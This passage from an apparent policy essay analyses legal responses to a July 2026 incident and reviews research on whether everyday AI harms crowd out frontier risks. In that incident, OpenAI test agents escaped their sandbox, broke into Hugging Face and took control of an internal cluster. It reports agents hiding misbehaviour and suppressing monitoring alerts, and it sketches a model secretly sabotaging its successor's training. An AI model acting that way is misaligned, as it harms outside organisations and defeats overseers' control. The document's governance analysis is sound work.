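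For the prototype, the explicit exclusions seem to outweigh the inference from Article 55, though a court could decide otherwise. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market cannot apply, and OpenAI had to assess its risks in full. But Sol's agents played the smaller part in the break-in. They copied one of the prototype's attack methods and put some private test data into a public dataset.

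The Commission could also argue from its view that a model counts as on the market when a company needs it internally to provide a product. OpenAI says it runs tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards its products need. But nearly all testing before release serves that purpose, so accepting the argument would leave almost nothing of the exclusion.

The Commission gained the power to impose fines only three weeks after the break-in, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for what it did in July. The Commission could answer that a poor risk assessment remained a violation for as long as the company relied on it. It may be planning to argue this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

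Even if the Commission won the legal argument, it would lack a good remedy. It can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but the prototype was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political support.

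Both readings have awkward consequences. If the Act applies only from release, a company can avoid European supervision of its most dangerous model by never releasing it. If the Act covers a model's whole life, EU officials can supervise experiments in San Francisco on a model that no European customer will ever use. The second result is easier to defend after the July 2026 break-in, because an agent that gets onto the internet can damage European computers even if it has no European customers.

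### The Commission's questions

The Commission's inquiry concerns Anthropic as well as OpenAI. During tests in the same period, an Anthropic model got onto the internet and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. In October Henna Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel that the office's requests to the most advanced developers cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

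In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

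Five months after the break-in, the authority with the best claim to jurisdiction was still collecting facts. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since it had no enforcement powers until August. But it was also asking how many incidents there had been and which places they affected, which it would already have known if there had been a working reporting system.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas in the United States

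Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which is a problem for any prosecution. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have broken the federal law against computer hacking. But that law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and no person decided to enter Hugging Face's. A legal nonprofit has still sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

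State attorneys general turned to consumer protection. Fifteen of them demanded information from OpenAI, and in August Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* attributes the break-in to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI had not released the model, but the mistake is understandable because consumer law usually starts with something a company has offered to the public.

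California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the state's two main claims. The first is that OpenAI was deceptive because it promised safety and security while developing models that it knew would cheat, hide their misbehavior and attack other companies' computers. The second is that the way OpenAI works endangers the public and is therefore a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

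OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed similar attacks by their models. This suggests that a judgment against one company would solve only part of the problem, though it does not excuse OpenAI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the danger that technology from across the AI industry may pose to consumers' digital security, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the Guardian. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

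### Consumer protection in place of a safety regulator

These cases rely on laws much older than frontier models, which is partly an advantage. Consumer law has no compute threshold, no list of high-risk uses and no explicit exclusion for research. Officials can avoid the dispute about whether a prototype is on the market by suing over what the company told the public and how it ran its business.

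A deception case compares a company's statements with its conduct. Suppose a developer's website says that it monitors all tests of its most capable models, but internal records show that it left one group of tests unmonitored. The state would have to prove only that the statement was likely to mislead people in a way that mattered to them, not that the tests were dangerous. A developer that had promised nothing would be much safer from such a claim even if its tests were worse, a weakness that SB 53 shares.

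The FTC can also act against an unfair practice if it shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because the injury only has to be likely, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. But the direct victim in July was another technology company, and OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected. The agency would need to explain how a failed test threatened ordinary consumers, perhaps through their accounts with companies that a future agent might break into.

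Much of the FTC's influence comes from settlements. Its data security orders have typically lasted 20 years and required an outside assessment every two years. A similar order for OpenAI would resemble the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but would cover only one company. Its terms would have to be specific, because in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to make its data security reasonable without saying how. A judge who wanted OpenAI to test its models safely would also have to say how, and there is no official standard for a secure test environment to refer to.

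Public nuisance law is more flexible, since a court can order a company to remove a hazard. But it is also slow, and an AI model may be obsolete within a year. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

The possible penalties are hard to predict. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. The demand for profits may bring in little from the prototype, because OpenAI never sold it.

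Of the four tests for an institutional home, the FTC and the attorneys general do best on information, because they can compel documents and testimony. Their mandates concern consumers and competition and do not mention loss of control. They employ few people who could judge whether a sandbox is secure, and they mostly need a court order or the company's consent to change how a developer works. They also tend to act late. Bonta opened his investigation in September, two months after the attack, and no law had given his office a right to observe the tests beforehand.

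The cases could still be useful. Discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, may produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI than any public body has now. According to Axios, Anthropic said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If companies change their practices to avoid such cases, consumer law will have partly worked as a safety rule, though each company will have to guess what the law requires.

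### A new standard example

By the end of 2026 the break-in had become a standard example of AI harm. Uuk's newsletter reports that Virkkunen cites it when she argues for international rules, and Bonta told reporters that the risks "are no longer hypothetical". Like the Grok scandal, the break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

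The break-in became famous partly because the agents attacked someone outside OpenAI. In the following week they also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which may have been a more serious failure. If they had done only that, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm. Warning signs had appeared in May and June, but the public learned of them only because OpenAI described them in August.

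The lessons for lawmakers also depend on what caused the event, which no public authority has established. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and had no power to compel anything. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it says so, but its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, for example whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, though it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent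 root cause investigations*).

A law based on this case would probably require secure sandboxes, monitoring of every test, and quick reporting of any unauthorized access. OpenAI has already adopted a version of these rules. When its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring such measures by law would be useful, and they might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

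They would work less well against a failure that was harder to detect. The July agents discussed their plans in tens of thousands of messages, and often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unauthorized. Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI has since found internal agents able to suppress monitoring alerts, and has found in its own research that more capable models are harder to supervise. If a law requires monitoring but doesn't require measuring how often the monitor misses something, a company could comply with a monitor that detects nothing.

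Such a law could also discourage testing. The agents broke in during an evaluation that was run with safeguards off to reveal dangerous abilities. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in this test. If regulators punish escapes during tests more severely than other failures, a developer can reduce its legal risk by running easier tests with safeguards on, but will then know less about what its models can do.

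Rules for developers' test environments would not cover other people's use of the same abilities either. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach a comparable level soon. Someone could then download such a model and tell it to attack a hospital, without a developer's test environment being involved.

Finally, the agents in July crossed from one company's computers into another's, a boundary that anyone could recognize afterwards. Suppose instead a developer lets a model write the training code for its successor, and the model makes small changes that cause the successor to hide its mistakes from reviewers. The model uses only the access it was given and contacts no outside computer, so there is no intrusion for another company to discover. A statute that based its definition of loss of control on the Hugging Face break-in would not require anyone to report these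 changes.

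## Whether visible harms crowd out the others: counts and experiments

The July 2026 break-in gave frontier risks a vivid case, ten years after COMPAS became one for biased scoring. There are three rival accounts of how the earlier cases affected frontier rules over that decade. On the displacement account, hiring tools, health software and deepfakes took up most of the limited time legislators had for AI. On the groundwork account, those cases produced laws and offices to which lawmakers later attached frontier rules. On the outside-causes account, more capable models, incidents and lobbying led to frontier rules, which would have come at about the same time whatever examples people had in mind.

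| Account | What counts should show | What experiments should show |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Places that legislate heavily on everyday harms neglect frontier risks | Messages about one kind of harm reduce interest in the other |
| Groundwork | Frontier rules appear where laws on everyday harms already exist, and use the same offices | Interest in one kind of harm carries over to the other |
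| Outside causes | Frontier rules follow new models, incidents and industry's wishes, with no link to earlier laws | The choice of example makes little difference |

Comparisons between places, and between people who received different messages, can tell us more about displacement than a count of frontier documents can. A low count would not confirm displacement, because the outside-causes account also predicts few such documents for the years when models were weak.

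### A thousand documents and 24 risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have classified about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they address. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, executive orders, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. According to CSET, researchers in the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current map uses the archive as of March 23, 2026.

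The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3 means it sets out measures against the risk, typically in a paragraph or more. For example, a bill whose preamble warns that AI systems might evade human control would get a 2 for that risk, or a 3 if it also set out how developers should test for it.

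According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. Discrimination and loss of control are in neither group.

Loss of control has no category of its own. The closest is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes systems that deceive people or spread copies of themselves. The dangerous capabilities category also includes self-copying, but groups it with weapons and mass persuasion. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" mostly covers people handing too many decisions to AI. The agents' joint attack on Hugging Face would also belong under multi-agent risks, one of the least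 covered categories.

### Federal documents and the most vulnerable sectors

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. These are some of their results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
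|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12%) | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Sexual deepfakes belong in the second row, though the paper's appendix, apparently by mistake, prints the description that covers them under the neighboring heading on weapons and cyberattacks.

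Whether the counts appear to support displacement depends on which categories are compared. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals, and a larger share of the documents that mention it treat it in detail. But when each is combined with a related category, neither pair clearly appears in more documents. Between 123 and 161 mention dangerous capabilities or AI's own goals, and between 87 and 171 mention discrimination or unequal performance, depending on how many mention both categories in a pair.

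The top row is a bigger problem for the displacement account. Cybersecurity appears in nearly four times as many federal documents as discrimination does, so if something crowded out loss of control, cybersecurity is a likelier candidate than hiring bias. Hung and colleagues suggest cybersecurity is covered more because risks get wider coverage when they match an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security.

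Their main question was whether federal attention goes to the sectors that need it. In late 2025, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), over three anonymous rounds. Hung and colleagues put these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of a risk's documents that mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1)/4 − share of documents.

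Fraud in finance, for example, has a rating of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Each sector's overall figure is the square root of the average of its 24 squared gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version also accounts for how detailed the documents are.

Finance and healthcare had the largest gaps in the second version. Healthcare appears in 170 of the 684 documents, compared with 415 for national security and 392 for public administration, so federal documents on AI did not concentrate on it, although it is a prominent domain. Hiring is harder to find in these figures because it takes place in every sector. The European Commission made its exception for recruitment in 2020 for the same reason.

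The gaps are useful only for ranking sectors, because ratings and document shares measure different things and not every document on fraud should be expected to discuss finance. Hung and colleagues also warn that a large gap doesn't show weak regulation. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without referring to it, so it omits most of the rules on banks and medical devices.

### What a mention is worth

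Hung and colleagues counted failed bills as well as laws in force, and gave every document the same weight. A president's executive order on AI therefore counts as much as a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible subject.

Of the 38 documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 28 do so in only a few sentences, without specific measures. The scores are uncertain because, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the language model tends to score coverage too high when a text uses governance vocabulary. Six documents are also a small sample for judging the reliability of about 24,000 scores (1,000 documents times 24 risks), and a systematic validation is still under way.

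The larger collection is mostly American and mostly federal, so it provides little evidence about Europe. It also leaves out most general law, so it undercounts American discrimination law, which consists largely of civil rights statutes older than the technology. The federal sample ends in January 2026, before the break-in, the Super Intelligence Force and the current bills in Congress. A count that included them would probably show more documents on loss of control.

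### State bills by subject

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts by category 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. High-risk decisions made up 11.7 percent, employment 9.6 percent and health 8.8 percent, or about 30 percent together. The two categories closest to frontier risks, "AI safety" and "frontier/foundation", made up 5.4 and 2.9 percent, or about 8 percent together.

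Introducing a bill is easy, however, and bills on everyday uses were not especially likely to pass. Among bills that would impose direct duties on companies, states enacted 15 percent of those about particular uses and 24 percent of those about particular technologies, such as chatbots and frontier models. No state passed a new standalone law on high-risk decisions that year.

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gets a very different result because it counts all 1,208 AI bills of that year. States enacted 144 of them, and 67 of the new laws, or 47 percent, restricted deepfakes. Deepfakes barely appear in Gluck and colleagues' tracker because it left out election laws and criminal code updates, where many deepfake rules belong.

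Only California and New York passed high-profile laws on frontier safety in 2025, but comparing 67 with two exaggerates the difference in effort. A victim of a sexual deepfake in Ohio gets little help from a Texas statute, so each state needs its own law. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states now prohibit such images. But a single frontier safety law in California can cover most leading American developers, so other states have less reason to write another.

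The subjects of state AI laws changed in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. Babwah Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado's retreat as the main example.

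If legislators' attention moved away from discrimination, most of it seems to have gone to children and chatbots, where the harms are also familiar, rather than to frontier models. Illinois was the only state on its way to a full frontier law that July, while Connecticut had adopted only protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 may have encouraged the attention to child safety, because it named that among the subjects that federal officials should leave to the states. But as Babwah Brennen notes, child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway.

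### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Counts can't show what caught a legislator's interest. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this on more than 7,300 state legislative offices, which covered nearly every state legislator in the country. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. It also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar.

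One story was about competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails and expert information raised it by 28 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had responded, about 13 would have responded after receiving either a story or expert information.

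The ethical and competitive versions did equally well. This is a problem for the displacement account if it assumes that cases with a sympathetic victim are especially good at attracting attention. A story about a wrongful arrest can get a legislator's attention, but so can a fact sheet or a story about China with no victim.

Well-staffed, professional legislatures engaged more with every kind of message, and so did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The second result is weak evidence against the groundwork account, under which experience should build interest, though experienced legislators may have had less need of an introductory webinar.

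Legislators who click a link won't necessarily vote for a bill, and they can click on one subject without dropping another. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, and none of the emails was about catastrophe or loss of control, so it can't show whether a story about an escaping model would have done as well as the one about Williams.

### The complaint that catastrophe distracts

The opposite complaint became prominent in 2023, when extinction entered mainstream debate about AI. The editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, also quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the same point in the title of an essay, "AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over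 the end-of-humanity hype".

Other critics charge that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", especially in the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes this earlier charge, but adds that existential risks should not be downplayed entirely. It also cites a UK House of Lords committee, which found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

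The complaint often includes a claim about money and power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from the harms AI causes today. The paper replies that a simpler explanation is ChatGPT, which both attracted investors and alarmed people about where the technology was heading. It adds that a larger industry need not get less scrutiny for the harm it does now. It does concede that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves could well distract from current harms, but it remains open whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction.

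Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

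Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people, concern about immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Change from control group | Clear after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, experiment 1 | +0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) | Yes |
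| AI's capability to cause them, experiment 3 | +0.12 (scale of 1 to 5) | No |
| Likelihood, experiment 2 | +0.36 (scale of 1 to 10) | No |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 | +0.07 (scale of 1 to 10) | No |
| Impact, experiment 2 | −0.42 (scale of 1 to 10) | Just short |
| Impact, experiment 3 | +0.11 (scale of 1 to 10) | No |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the complaint. That drop was about 5 percent of the scale's range, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them.

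*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes concludes more cautiously, in a University of Zurich release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her caution is justified because the participants were members of the public who had just read a few headlines, and they could rate every harm as serious. A legislature with one free week before its session ends can't act on every harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

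The article also focuses mainly on how existential headlines affect concern about immediate harms. Displacement would be the reverse effect, where stories about biased hiring or deepfakes make people care less about losing control of AI. The group that read only about immediate harms could help to test for this, but the article's main analysis doesn't address it.

Some campaigners now expect everyday harms to help their cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure for AI governance. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, a campaign about chatbots and children could build support for regulating AI more broadly, though it might also produce only a law on chatbots.

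The federal counts also give little support to the distraction complaint. Labor harms, such as inequality and worse jobs, appear in 36 documents, and AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38. So few documents discuss rogue AI that they are very unlikely to have crowded out inequality and worse jobs.

### How the three accounts fare

The displacement account fits the comparison between states least well. California and New York passed the first two frontier safety laws in 2025, and they also passed that year's two laws on companion chatbots. Illinois, the third state with a frontier law, had already regulated video interviews and AI therapy. Colorado fits the account better, since it spent two years on discrimination and passed no frontier law, but it also has few frontier developers to regulate.

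This pattern doesn't prove the groundwork account, because a third factor, legislative capacity, could explain both kinds of law. California, New York and Illinois have large, professional legislatures, which responded more to every message in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. A legislature with many full-time staff can work on deepfakes and frontier models in the same session. Displacement may well occur in states where legislators meet for only a month or two a year, but most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

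Research on how AI first reached state legislatures partly supports the groundwork view. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 legislators and studied debates over laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found that AI had no "obvious institutional home", so sponsors attached it to whichever existing policy area offered the best chance of success, such as insurance pricing. They call this strategy subsystem shopping.

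The sponsors of frontier laws similarly gave the work to emergency agencies and a financial regulator. But nobody created those agencies because of hiring tools, health algorithms or deepfakes, so frontier rules in the United States rely mostly on institutions older than AI policy. The account fits Europe better. Legislators there added the chapter on general-purpose models to a statute they had designed around high-risk uses, and the same AI Office can now supervise both a frontier model and a chatbot that makes fake nudes.

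Several findings favor outside causes. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing similar efforts, and described it as part of a de facto national standard set by a few large states. The bill's content can't fully explain the change, since its compulsory audits make it stricter than the laws of California and New York. A company that already has to comply in two large states has less to lose from a third and could benefit from uniform rules.

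Other research suggests that economic and geopolitical competition has crowded out attention to both kinds of harm. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that American AI policy paid a good deal of attention to social and ethical questions, but that this attention was partly superficial and officials put innovation and rivalry with other countries first. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) reports that public discussion of AI influenced federal policymakers' attention only when it concerned the economy. Advocates for rejected job applicants and advocates for frontier safety may therefore both have lost attention to economic and geopolitical concerns.

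Outside causes, such as model capabilities, explain the timing of frontier rules better than their content. In 2022 the EU Council made developers' duties depend on possible high-risk uses, and when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law should consider whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment. Lawmakers took both ideas from rules written for everyday uses, not from model capabilities. Explanations based on outside causes are also hard to refute, because companies release new models so often that any statute will closely follow a release.

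A fairer test would compare how lawmakers spent their time before and after the July break-in. If the displacement account is right, committees that took up frontier bills in the fall of 2026 should have held fewer hearings on hiring, health and deepfakes than they otherwise would have. The rate should have stayed about the same if these topics don't compete with frontier bills, as other accounts claim.
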